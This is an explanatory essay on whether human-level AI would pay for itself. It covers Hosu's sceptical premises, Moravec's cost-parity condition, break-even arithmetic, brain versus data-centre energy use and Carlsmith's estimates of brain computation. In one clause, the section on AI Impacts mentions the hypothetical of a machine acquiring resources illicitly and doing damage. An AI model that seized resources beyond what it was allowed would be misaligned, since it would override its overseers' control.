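# Whether human-level AI is economically feasible: the low cost of brains and the difficulty of measuring intelligence

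## The argument that human-level AI would not pay

Human-level AI is a system that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people do. It is economically feasible if its work would bring in more money than developers spend on building and running it. Most debate concerns whether and when anyone can build such a system, but some sceptics argue that it would not pay for itself. People are plentiful and most of them work for little, so on this view a machine that merely matched a person would be an expensive substitute for human labour. The sceptics add that engineers have no usable definition of general intelligence, and therefore no target to aim at if they want to build a machine that surpasses people.

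Economists of automation also distinguish between what a machine can do and what it is profitable to have a machine do. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which tasks firms could cost-effectively automate with computer vision, software that interprets images. They argue that earlier studies of "AI exposure" could not predict how fast automation would spread because those studies measured AI's overall potential to affect an area of work. The sceptical argument applies the same distinction to all intellectual work.

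### The premises

Hosu (2019), in *Artificial general intelligence is here, and it's useless*, put the whole case in a few pages. George Hosu, who was building open-source machine-learning software, posted the essay on 23 October 2019 under the username George3d6 on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in the dangers of advanced AI. Readers there voted it down to a score of minus 8 and left 22 comments, some of which bear on the argument. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is Hosu's name for a machine with the breadth of human ability. Restated as premises, the essay comes to this:

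1. General intelligences already exist by the billion. Hosu counted 7,714,576,923 of them, the estimated human population, and put the price of hiring most of them at under $2 an hour.
2. Machines of the same kind would cost more than people do.
3. More minds would add little, because time and physical resources may hold progress back more than any shortage of intelligence.
4. Nobody can define superhuman intelligence well enough to build towards it.
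5. Nobody can afford to test for it, since in the end the test would mean handing real resources to unproven machines.

Premises 1 to 3 are about cost relative to return, while premises 4 and 5 are about measurement. The expense in premise 5 comes from the lack of a good measure, so a cheap and reliable test would remove it.

The cost premises could be false while the measurement premises are true, or the reverse. If a machine could do an accountant's work for a tenth of an accountant's pay, firms would buy it even if nobody had defined intelligence, because they would only need to check the accounts. A perfect test of general intelligence would refute the measurement premises, but if a machine that passed it cost $1,000 an hour to run, firms would still hire a person who charges $25.

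Hosu's conclusion needs both the cost premises and the measurement premises (4 and 5), because each group answers a different objection. Someone who accepts that a few million more average minds would change little can still object that quality matters more, and that a few dozen copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would change a great deal. Hosu anticipates this objection and answers that developers cannot steer towards exceptional minds if people do not agree on what makes a mind exceptional. But Hosu also grants that people could probably agree on a definition of "average" intelligence, and that their definitions diverge only towards the top of the range. The measurement premises, even if true, are therefore no obstacle to a machine that matches ordinary people, and the sceptic's case against such a machine rests on the cost premises alone.

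Hosu claimed less for the argument than the title suggests. In the comments, Hosu conceded that such arguments "don't disprove AGI" and said the opening point about cheap human brains was only meant as a premise for what follows. Hosu was not sceptical of machine learning in general, and ended the essay expecting tremendous progress from specialised systems. The ending also compares a human-like machine to a hammer that doubles as a teaspoon, on the grounds that tools do well by being good at one job.

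### Models, training and inference

Premise 2 compares the cost of a person with the cost of a machine, which has two parts, training and inference. The machines here are models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. Developers give the program examples (mostly text, for a language model), measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce that error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The training cost is a one-off expense shared by all copies of the model. Inference is running the finished model on a task, and its cost recurs with every task.

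A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of a word, and developers charge users by the token. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, if a model reads and writes a total of half a million tokens to do a job, the inference cost is $5. The cost ratio is the inference cost divided by what a person would earn for the same job. If the job would take a person an hour at $25 an hour, the cost ratio is 0.2.

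AI models process tokens by doing arithmetic. A FLOP, or floating point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a computer performs per second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the development of AI, points out that the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training to identify models that pose "systemic risks". A chip that performed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years, to do that much arithmetic. Ten thousand such chips working without pause would need about twelve days.

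One of Hosu's comparisons looks wrong once training costs are separated from running costs. Hosu put the upkeep of a person at $5 to $50 a day and called this much less than the cost of a server farm for training a complex model. But daily upkeep is a running cost, so it should be compared with the cost of inference. The human equivalent of training is upbringing and schooling, which Hosu's figure leaves out. The essay's other evidence does compare like with like. According to Hosu, Amazon was using human workers for some of the language tasks behind Alexa, its voice assistant, because they cost somewhat less than machine learning. That is a fair point about one product in 2019, but it cannot support a claim about all machines at all dates.

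### Human-level at what price?

The phrase "human-level AI" has obscured the question of cost because it has two meanings. It can mean a machine that matches people at any cost and speed, or one that could replace a person because it is as cheap and works in the same situations. AI Impacts (2014), a project that researches when advanced AI might arrive and what would follow, asks whether a system that reproduced human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year would count. It would in the first sense but not in the second, since the same money could employ 200,000 people at $50,000 each.

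Which sense matters depends on the question. AI Impacts uses the "at any cost" sense for questions such as how people would react to such a machine, or whether it would acquire resources illicitly and do damage. A single hugely expensive system would be enough to raise these questions. It uses the "at human cost" sense for questions about the labour market, very fast economic growth, and the possibility that AI systems take over AI development and speed it up. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, adds that human-level AI at any cost could plausibly arrive years before human-level AI at human cost and should be much less exciting economically, but that people often imagine the two as one event.

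For clarity, this section uses "human-level" for ability alone and "cost parity" for the point at which a machine does a piece of work for no more than a person would charge. Some definitions combine ability and price. The expert surveys that AI Impacts cites from 2016 and 2022 asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Forecasts of that event therefore depend on prices as much as on ability. In premise 2 of his argument, Hosu in effect denies that machines will reach cost parity. The premise is compatible with somebody building a human-level machine as an expensive curiosity.

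This condition goes back at least to the 1990s, when Moravec (1998), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that human-like machines "will make economic sense only when they cost less than humans". Moravec judged that the biggest supercomputers of the day were within a factor of a hundred of the power needed to mimic a human mind, and that their successors a decade later would have more than enough. But Moravec did not expect anyone to use supercomputers for that purpose, because they cost tens of millions of dollars each, scientists needed them for simulations that had no cheaper substitute, and "millions of inexpensive original-model humans" were already available.

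This is nearly the same as Hosu's first two premises, stated 21 years earlier, but Moravec drew a different conclusion. The cost of computation had been falling for a century, so Moravec predicted that, at the going rate, hardware cheap enough to meet the condition would appear in the 2020s. The main disagreement between the two is whether the price gap will last. Hosu showed that machines cost more than people in 2019, which supports the view that human-level AI does not pay yet. To argue that it never will, one would also have to explain why the cost of machines should stop falling before it reaches the cost of people.

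Moravec also set a price threshold of about $1,000 for the machine's "brain", which was probably far too strict. Grace (2015) calculated that a $1,000 machine that lasts a few years and does useful work for only 40 hours a week costs about $0.16 an hour, while the work could earn at least several hundred times that. Grace's own threshold was about $1 million, for a machine that lasts three years and replaces someone paid around $50 an hour. That assumes the machine works about 18 hours a day. At 40 hours a week, the work would be worth about $312,000 over three years, which is still about 300 times Moravec's figure. On the price trends Grace used, a threshold of $1 million would be met a little over a decade sooner than one of $1,000.

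### The condition for paying

Moravec's rule covers the price of a machine that someone already knows how to make. A developer must also recover what it cost to get that far. Let *w* be the hourly wage of the person who would otherwise do the work, and *c* the cost of running the machine on as much work as that person does in an hour. Let *H* be the number of such hours that the developer sells before the model goes out of use, and *F* the fixed cost, chiefly training. A customer who can hire a person for *w* will not pay more than *w* for the machine, so each hour sold leaves the developer at most *w* − *c*. The project pays only if

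(*w* − *c*) × *H* > *F*.

If the fixed cost is $10 billion, the wage is $25 an hour and the running cost is $5 an hour, each hour of work sold leaves $20 to cover the fixed cost. The developer must then sell more than 500 million hours to make a profit, or 250,000 work-years of 2,000 hours each. That is a large business but a small part of the world's labour, equal to one year's work from about one in every 30,000 of Hosu's 7.7 billion people. Other values give very different answers.

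| Wage (*w*) | Running cost (*c*) | Fixed cost (*F*) | Hours to break even | Work-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $5 | $10 billion | 500 million | 250,000 |
| $25 | $5 | $40 billion | 2 billion | 1 million |
| $25 | $20 | $10 billion | 2 billion | 1 million |
| $25 | $24 | $10 billion | 10 billion | 5 million |
| $2 | $1 | $10 billion | 10 billion | 5 million |
| $2 | $5 | $10 billion | never | never |

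The last row shows Hosu's argument most clearly. Where people work for $2 an hour and the machine costs $5 an hour to run, every sale loses money, however many there are. The first row has the same machine with the same fixed cost, and differs only in the wage. Premise 1 therefore depends heavily on the $2 figure. The condition should use the wage for the particular work the machine does. Even if most people would accept $2 an hour, employers in much of the world pay accountants and programmers far more, so a machine that loses money in one trade or country can be very profitable in another.

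Ten billion dollars is a plausible order of magnitude for *F*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The 2026 figure covers running models for customers as well as training and experiments, so it is not the training cost of any one model. But it shows that a single developer can spend this much.

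The condition is in some ways too favorable to the machine. It assumes the developer keeps the entire gap between wage and running cost, but in practice customers want a discount before they change how they work, and rival developers push the price down further. If the developer charges half the wage, $12.50, the margin in the first row shrinks to $7.50 and the break-even point rises to about 1.3 billion hours. Someone may also have to check the machine's output, and the cost of that person's time belongs in *c*. The developer also has to sell all those hours before a better model makes this one obsolete.

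The argument also errs in the other direction, because the wage caps the price only for work that a person could do instead. AI Impacts observes that a machine at least as good as people at every skill would in practice be far better at many of them, as computers already are at arithmetic, and that companies already pay more for some machines than for a human. It gives the example of a microscope, which employers do not price by the wage of a person examining the slide by eye. For such work, *w* is not the ceiling, and the developer can charge whatever the result is worth to the buyer.

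### Why copying matters

Nobody would spend $10 billion on educating one person. A career of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year comes to 80,000 hours, so an investor who made $20 an hour would get back at most $1.6 million. To recover $10 billion, the investor would have to make $125,000 an hour. The number of hours a person can work, *H*, is limited, and raising and educating the next person costs about as much as the last.

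Software has no such limit. Moravec saw this in the speech-recognition and text-reading programs of the 1990s, which took months or years to train, after which each customer's copy was "born" fully educated. He expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside the robots. Developers now do something similar. They commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computation, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* calls this property "train-once-deploy-many". Because one training run can serve many copies, a developer can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one human. If 100,000 copies each did an hour's worth of human work per hour, around the clock, they would deliver the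 500 million hours of the worked example in about seven months.

The fixed cost per hour, *F* divided by *H*, shrinks as sales grow. A fixed cost of $10 billion adds $20 to each hour when spread over 500 million hours, $2 over 5 billion, and 20 cents over 50 billion. With enough customers, the full cost of an hour's work falls almost to *c*.

A LessWrong commenter argued to Hosu that an employer has to recruit and train people one at a time, whereas a model that already performs well needs only more hardware. Hosu agreed in theory but said the argument that human-level AI would not pay did not rest on the cost of replication. Hosu added that copying was harder in practice than it sounded, pointing to the growing number of people companies employed to maintain machine-learning systems, some of whom struggled even to get published code to run on a new computer.

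The maintenance objection concerns *c*, because maintenance adds human labor to the cost of each machine hour, by an amount that varies with the product. Replication overcomes the objection that training is too expensive, provided the market is large enough. It does not help if a machine's running cost exceeds the wage, because each additional copy adds to the loss.

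## What a brain costs to run, and how data centres compare

Hosu's first premise is that human minds are cheap, and counting energy alone, they are far cheaper than Hosu claimed. An adult brain needs about 400 kilocalories a day, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, or about 20 watts. This usual figure is at the top of the 10–20 watt range given in *Information Thermodynamics*. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses 20–25% of its energy. Physiologists can infer its energy use from the oxygen it consumes, since brain cells get nearly all their energy by burning glucose.

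A 20-watt brain uses 20 watt-hours (Wh), or 0.02 kilowatt-hours (kWh), every hour. At an electricity price of $0.10 per kWh, that much energy would cost a fifth of a cent an hour, or less than $18 a year.

Neurons use most of this energy to signal to each other. *The restless brain* puts the share at 60–80%, but warns that the basis for this estimate calls for caution. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* cites work on rats and humans in which signalling used about four times as much energy as everything else, or about 80% of the total. Researchers have disagreed about which part of signalling uses the most energy. Early calculations pointed to the electrical pulses that travel along a neuron, while later experiments and a corrected calculation pointed to the synapses, the junctions between neurons.

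Computer chips also spend most of their energy moving information. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching them from memory can take 64,000 times as much.

Hard thinking adds little to the brain's energy use. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) describes a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues of studies of glucose use and blood flow in the brain, which concluded that demanding tasks take only about 5% more energy than rest. An hour of accounting uses 20 Wh if one counts the whole brain, or 1 Wh if one counts only the extra effort. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, argues for counting the whole brain because a person cannot switch off the other processes. That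 seems right for a comparison with machines, since their electricity use also includes idle power.

### Four prices of a human mind

The sceptical argument conflates four prices that differ by a factor of thousands. The table gives each per hour of work, for someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years.

| Price | Basis | Per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's energy | 20 watts at $0.10 per kWh | $0.002 |
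| The whole body's upkeep | Hosu's $5 to $50 a day | $0.91 to $9.13 |
| Upbringing and schooling | An illustrative $300,000 over 20 years | $3.75 |
| The wage | The $25 of the earlier example | $25 |

Employers pay only the wage. Parents and taxpayers pay for most of a worker's upbringing and schooling, and workers buy their own food and housing from their wages. In the long run a wage has to cover a worker's upkeep, but it doesn't depend on how much energy the worker's brain uses. A surgeon's brain uses about as much power as a cleaner's, and a programmer who moves to a richer country may earn several times as much with the same brain.

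In the condition for paying, *w* is therefore $25 an hour, or $2 if Hosu is right about the worker, and not a fifth of a cent. At $0.10 per kWh, $25 buys 250 kWh, enough to run a machine for an hour at 12,500 times the power of a brain, and $2 buys enough to run one at 1,000 times.

*Information Thermodynamics* compares the brain with a supercomputer that drew about 400 kilowatts for a "realistic" simulation in the Blue Brain Project, an attempt to model brain tissue in detail. The supercomputer used 20,000 times as much power as a brain, but its electricity would cost $40 an hour, less than twice the wage in the example. The simulation could not do an accountant's job, and the price excludes hardware. Still, the comparison illustrates that energy is a weak constraint when the alternative is paying a salary.

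Commenters on the LessWrong post *Brain Efficiency* made similar points. One argued that $2,000 a year of energy for each AI agent would be "nothing" for a machine with general intelligence, although hardware and buildings would add to the cost. Another said that birds fly very far per calorie, but a plane reaches London sooner and can still be cheaper because jet fuel is an easier source of energy than food.

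### Raising a person and training a model

At an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, an interviewer asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about the energy that AI needs. Altman replied that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*. He counted about 20 years of life and food, plus the evolution of the 100 billion people who had ever lived. He argued that a fair comparison would leave out training and count only the energy that a person and a model each use to answer a question. By that measure, he said, AI had "probably" already caught up.

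A human body uses about 17,500 kWh over 20 years, or $1,750 of electricity, based on the figure of about 100 watts in Olin-Ammentorp's review. The review also estimates that 25 years of human life takes as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The most advanced models may have more than a trillion parameters, so training one takes far more energy than raising a child.

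A trained model can be copied, so the energy used to train it can be spread across many workers. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) assumes that AI hardware in real use performs about 10¹² FLOP per joule. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, would take about 2.8 million kWh, as much energy as raising 160 people to the age of 20. If the model's copies together did the work of more than 160 people, training it would have used less energy per worker than raising a person to that age.

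Altman's appeal to evolution does not favour either brains or language models. Developers train the models on text that people wrote, so the models depend on the same 100 billion ancestors.

Sridhar Vembu, the chief scientist of the software company Zoho, objected to equating technology with human beings, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*. Besides this moral objection, the comparison has an accounting problem. Parents do not raise children to get questions answered, and people eat whether or not anyone hires them. If a firm replaces an accountant with a model, the accountant still eats, so the model's electricity is an additional use of energy.

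### Energy per word

Altman's claim about answering questions is easier to test, but not by comparing watts. A modern AI chip draws hundreds of watts and a brain about 20. As Olin-Ammentorp points out, these figures don't measure how much work each does in a given time. A chip can write to many users at once, and faster than any of them could type.

Olin-Ammentorp therefore compared energy per word. People talk at about 200 words a minute, and mostly between 100 and 300. A 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules a minute, or 6 joules per word at 200 words a minute. Olin-Ammentorp then took published benchmark results for 12 language models on Nvidia's data-centre chips and assumed two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than the brain.

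Some of the assumptions behind this result favour the brain, and others favour the machine. Using speech as the baseline favours the brain, because talking is about the fastest way for a person to produce words. Someone who drafts 500 words of a report in an hour uses 144 joules of brain energy per word. The benchmark favours the machine by counting only the energy the GPUs use. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) metered a whole server and found that the GPUs accounted for just 55–59% of its consumption.

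Energy use also depends on model size. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.002 Wh per output token, or about 0.5 to 10 joules per word at three-quarters of a word per token. The brain's 6 joules per word falls inside that range, so smaller models use less energy per word than a person talking, but the largest may use more.

The machine's advantage also depends on batching, or processing several users' requests together. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and one fetch can serve every request in the batch. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as roughly *m* + *s*/*b*, where *b* is the number of requests in the batch, *s* is the energy they share and *m* is the energy each request adds. In a batch of 20, each request's share of *s* is a twentieth of what it would be alone. A person can think efficiently about one thing at a time,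 without batching.

### Energy per task

Words are a poor unit for measuring a model's work, since it may write thousands before giving a short answer. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy AI uses per task. Earlier estimates for a single chatbot answer differed by a factor of about a hundred. Bahi attributes most of the disagreement to researchers counting different things and considering different tasks. Google, for instance, reported 0.24 Wh for a typical text request to its Gemini assistant, but 0.10 Wh when counting only the active AI chips.

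Bahi adjusted the estimates to cover the whole server plus cooling and other overheads, and took the median for each kind of task. The median for a short chat answer is 0.34 Wh, the same figure Altman gave in June 2025 for an average ChatGPT query. Five independent estimates for ordinary chat systems agree to within a factor of 1.8.

Luo and colleagues instead measured the energy a server used while running a model with 27 billion parameters. They gave the model 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, which it worked on as an agent, running commands, reading files and editing code. They also gave it problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. The table shows how long a brain or a whole body would take to use the same amount of energy.

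| Piece of work | Energy | Brain (20 watts) | Body (100 watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer, median estimate | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Answer with extended reasoning, median estimate | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| AIME problem, metered with one user | 87 Wh | 4.4 hours | 52 minutes |
| Coding-agent task, median estimate | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| SWE-bench task, metered with one user | 830 Wh | 42 hours | 8.3 hours |

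Altman's "probably" holds for short answers that would take a person more than a minute to compose. For agents, it depends on how much energy the system uses. An agent that uses 150 Wh on a task uses less energy than a brain if the task would take a person longer than a working day. At 830 Wh the threshold rises to 42 hours, and few software fixes take a person that long, so the brain usually uses much less energy.

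Neither agent figure describes a commercial service at full load. Bahi's value rests on analysts' estimates, mostly from token counts, and not on metered machines. Luo and colleagues metered theirs, but their server handled one request at a time. Their agent used 63 times as much energy per token as the same machine did when it was busy with many chat requests. They attribute this to the lack of batching, the growing record of earlier steps that the model had to process, and the time the GPUs sat idle while commands ran. Small test set-ups of this kind tend to overstate the energy use of large, busy deployments, according to *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025). A review from November 2026, *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), still describes the energy use of agents as largely unexplored.

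Agents also process far more tokens than they generate, so energy per output token is a misleading measure for them. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites an analysis of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which the median agent request contained 68,000 tokens of context and produced 247 tokens of output. The system had already processed about 93% of that context and could reuse the stored results, leaving about 5,000 tokens to process.

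Failed attempts also use energy, so an agent that completes half of its tasks uses twice as much energy per completed task as per attempt. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) notes that this gap grows on longer and harder tasks, where agents fail more often.

The choice of model can matter more than any of these corrections. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that open-weight models (those anyone can download) scoring above 80% on AIME, a maths contest, used between 1.5 and 50 Wh of GPU energy per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware. The contest allows three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each, in which a contestant's brain uses 4 Wh. The models' energy use therefore ranged from less than half of the brain's to over twelve times as much.

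These differences hardly matter to an employer. The 830 Wh that Luo and colleagues measured costs about 8 cents at $0.10 per kWh, which a worker on $25 an hour earns in 12 seconds. Even where the machine uses 40 times as much energy as a brain would, the cost of its electricity is negligible compared with the price of labour. Customers also have to pay for the chips, the buildings and the developer's margin, so a sceptic who argues that AI costs too much has to base the argument on those expenses.

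### All brains and all data centres

The world's 8.2 billion human brains, at 20 watts each, draw 164 gigawatts, or about 1,440 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, April 2026). In November 2026 the agency projected that they would use 1,000 TWh by 2030 under governments' stated policies (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). Data centres therefore use about a third as much energy as human brains, and by 2030 they may use about 70% as much.

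Bahi cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that servers built for AI will use 31% of data-centre electricity in 2026. Much of the rest goes on ordinary computing such as video and payments.

Together, human brains use as much power as a major industry, although that power comes from food and nobody meters it. The totals don't show whether brains or data centres think more efficiently, because they don't measure what either produces. The total for brains includes the energy used for sleep and for regulating the body, and a data centre can use a lot of electricity on work that nobody needed.

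Sharma calculates that data centres used about 0.24% of the world's primary energy in 2024, and concludes that physical capacity is not what limits machine cognition. That small share gives little support to the idea that energy will keep machines from competing with people.

That conclusion is more certain for the near future than for a complete replacement of human thought. If a brain performs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the middle of a range that spans a factor of a hundred, then Sharma's figure for hardware efficiency implies that an equivalent machine would need 10 kilowatts. Its electricity would cost $1 an hour, less than even Hosu's $2 wage. But 8.2 billion such machines would need about four times the world's current total energy use. At today's efficiency, energy could therefore stop machines from matching the computation of the whole human population, even though each machine would be affordable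 to employ.

Demand could grow quickly even without such a replacement. If a billion people each gave a coding agent ten tasks a day at 150 Wh per task, the agents would draw an average of 62.5 gigawatts, compared with about 55 gigawatts for all data centres in 2025. *Photons = Tokens* argues that each large fall in the price of tokens has increased their use so much that total energy use rises even as the energy per token falls.

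### Landauer's limit and intelligence per joule

Physics sets a very low minimum on the energy needed for computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 joules of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature. Erasing a bit means forcing a memory cell that could hold either 0 or 1 into a known state. This makes the memory more orderly, so the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to become more disorderly by at least the same amount. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule could erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

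Real hardware uses far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. The memory fetch in the earlier example takes about 1.3 nanojoules for two 32-bit numbers, about seven billion times the minimum for erasing 64 bits. The limit applies only to irreversible steps, so a computer that could run its steps backwards might in principle use even less. Landauer's limit is therefore no reason to expect the energy needed for a given computation to stop falling soon, though this doesn't guarantee that engineers will make chips much more efficient.

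Sharma estimates that the brain performs between 5 × 10¹³ and 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, compared with 10¹² for AI hardware in real use. Many models still did better than the brain in the comparison per word, possibly because the brain uses many more operations for each word.

Some researchers want to measure intelligence per unit of energy directly. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, divides a system's power by its intelligence, which Perrier defines as a weighted sum of its scores on a set of tasks. The bound follows in three steps:

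1. Suppose a system has to erase at least *N* bits in *t* seconds, and that its hardware uses *V* times the Landauer minimum, *L*, for each. It then draws *VNL*/*t* watts.
2. Perrier assumes that intelligence cannot exceed *αN*, where *α* stands for how much useful intelligence each erasure can yield.
3. Dividing power by intelligence cancels *N*, so a unit of intelligence needs at least *VL*/(*αt*) watts.

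In the formula, less wasteful hardware (a lower *V*) and better algorithms (a higher *α*) are separate ways to save energy. But the formula can't be used to calculate a number for a brain or a data centre, because nobody knows *α* for either and someone has to choose how to weight the tasks. Perrier also acknowledges that the link between intelligence and erasure is an assumption, and that it is unclear how generally it holds. Hosu's fourth premise, that nobody can define intelligence well enough, is therefore as much of a problem for a ratio of watts to intelligence as for a test of intelligence alone.

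*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes two measures of intelligence, both in bits per joule. The first is how much new information about the structure of its environment a system stores per joule. The second is how much control the system has per joule, based on the number of distinguishable outcomes its actions can reliably bring about. A system that can steer the world into any of eight distinguishable states has three bits of control.

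In a worked example, Takahashi and Hayashi compare two language models trained on the same text, one with 410 million parameters and one with a billion. The larger model predicts test text better and needs about 0.45 fewer bits to encode each token, which saves 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Training it took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, so it saved about 0.1 bits per extra joule.

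Takahashi and Hayashi stress that such figures depend on the benchmark and the accounting rules. The length of the test text is one of those rules. With ten billion tokens instead of one billion, the same two models would score one bit per joule.

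## How much computation a brain performs

Chips cost far more than the electricity they use, so the price of a machine that thinks as well as a person depends mainly on how many chips it needs. One way to estimate that number is to work out how many FLOP/s a computer would need to match a human brain. Published estimates range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, largely because researchers have meant different things by "match".

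### Three ways to match a brain

A computer could simulate the brain's biology, tracking the voltages and chemicals inside each cell. It could instead reproduce the outputs each part of the brain gives for its inputs, without simulating the chemistry. Or it could perform the same tasks by another method, with no parts that correspond to parts of a brain.

Simulating a system in more detail can take far more computation to produce the same result. For example, a computer can multiply two 32-bit numbers in one operation. Simulating a simple multiplier circuit at the level of logic gates would require evaluating about 6,000 gates. Simulating the voltage of each of the circuit's roughly 30,000 transistors over 100 time-steps, at 10 FLOP per transistor per step, would take 30 million FLOP.

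Estimates for brains also vary widely. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites figures by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for simulations at different levels of detail. These range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of neuron populations to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that tracks the random behaviour of single molecules. Most participants at a workshop on brain emulation seemed to expect that the necessary level of detail would require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

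An employer who wants the accounts done needs an AI that can do accounting, whether or not it simulates neurons. If simulating a brain would work, the cost of the simulation is the most a developer would have to spend, and a cheaper method may exist.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. He estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do, given the right software. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge to learn how many would be enough for a new one, though a better design might need fewer.

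Carlsmith gives most weight to a count of spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons fire to signal to each other. The arithmetic goes as follows:

1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. A neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second.
3. A computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to work out the effect of each arriving spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

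The firing rate Carlsmith uses is lower than in many earlier estimates, some of which used about 100 spikes a second. It relies on a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, who estimated from the energy spikes use that neurons in the cortex fire an average of 0.16 times a second. Lennie found that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

The low figure of 1 FLOP per spike comes from a simple model in which each arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which a computer can represent with one addition. Real synapses are more complicated in ways such as the timing of a spike's effect, which builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds. One researcher assigns 40 FLOP to that alone. The high figure of 100 allows for this and for some unknowns.

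A computer also has to calculate when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, which again comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The top of that range would be enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, but Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think that much detail unnecessary.

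The amount of computation learning requires is more uncertain, though Carlsmith thinks it plausibly fits within the same range. The brain's other signals probably add little, because most are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron.

The second method takes a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, and scales up the machine's computation to the whole brain. One image classifier of the time used 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise ten pictures a second, and at that rate the classifier would use 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle case assumes that a classifier as good as a person would need 100 times as much, and that 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain does the equivalent work. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith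 calls the inputs "very made-up" and doubts that the comparison is well defined.

Scaling up from the retina can give higher estimates. According to Carlsmith's shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), neural networks that predict the retina's output use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain. Scaling up Moravec's older estimate, which assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵. Carlsmith treats the higher figures as only weak evidence that the estimate from counting spikes is too low, because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the retina's task requires.

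The brain's energy use suggests an upper limit on its computation. On the brain's 20 watts, a computer operating exactly at Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, that computer could perform at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith does not regard this as a strict bound, because the brain may not work by anything like FLOPs and reversible computing could in principle avoid Landauer's limit.

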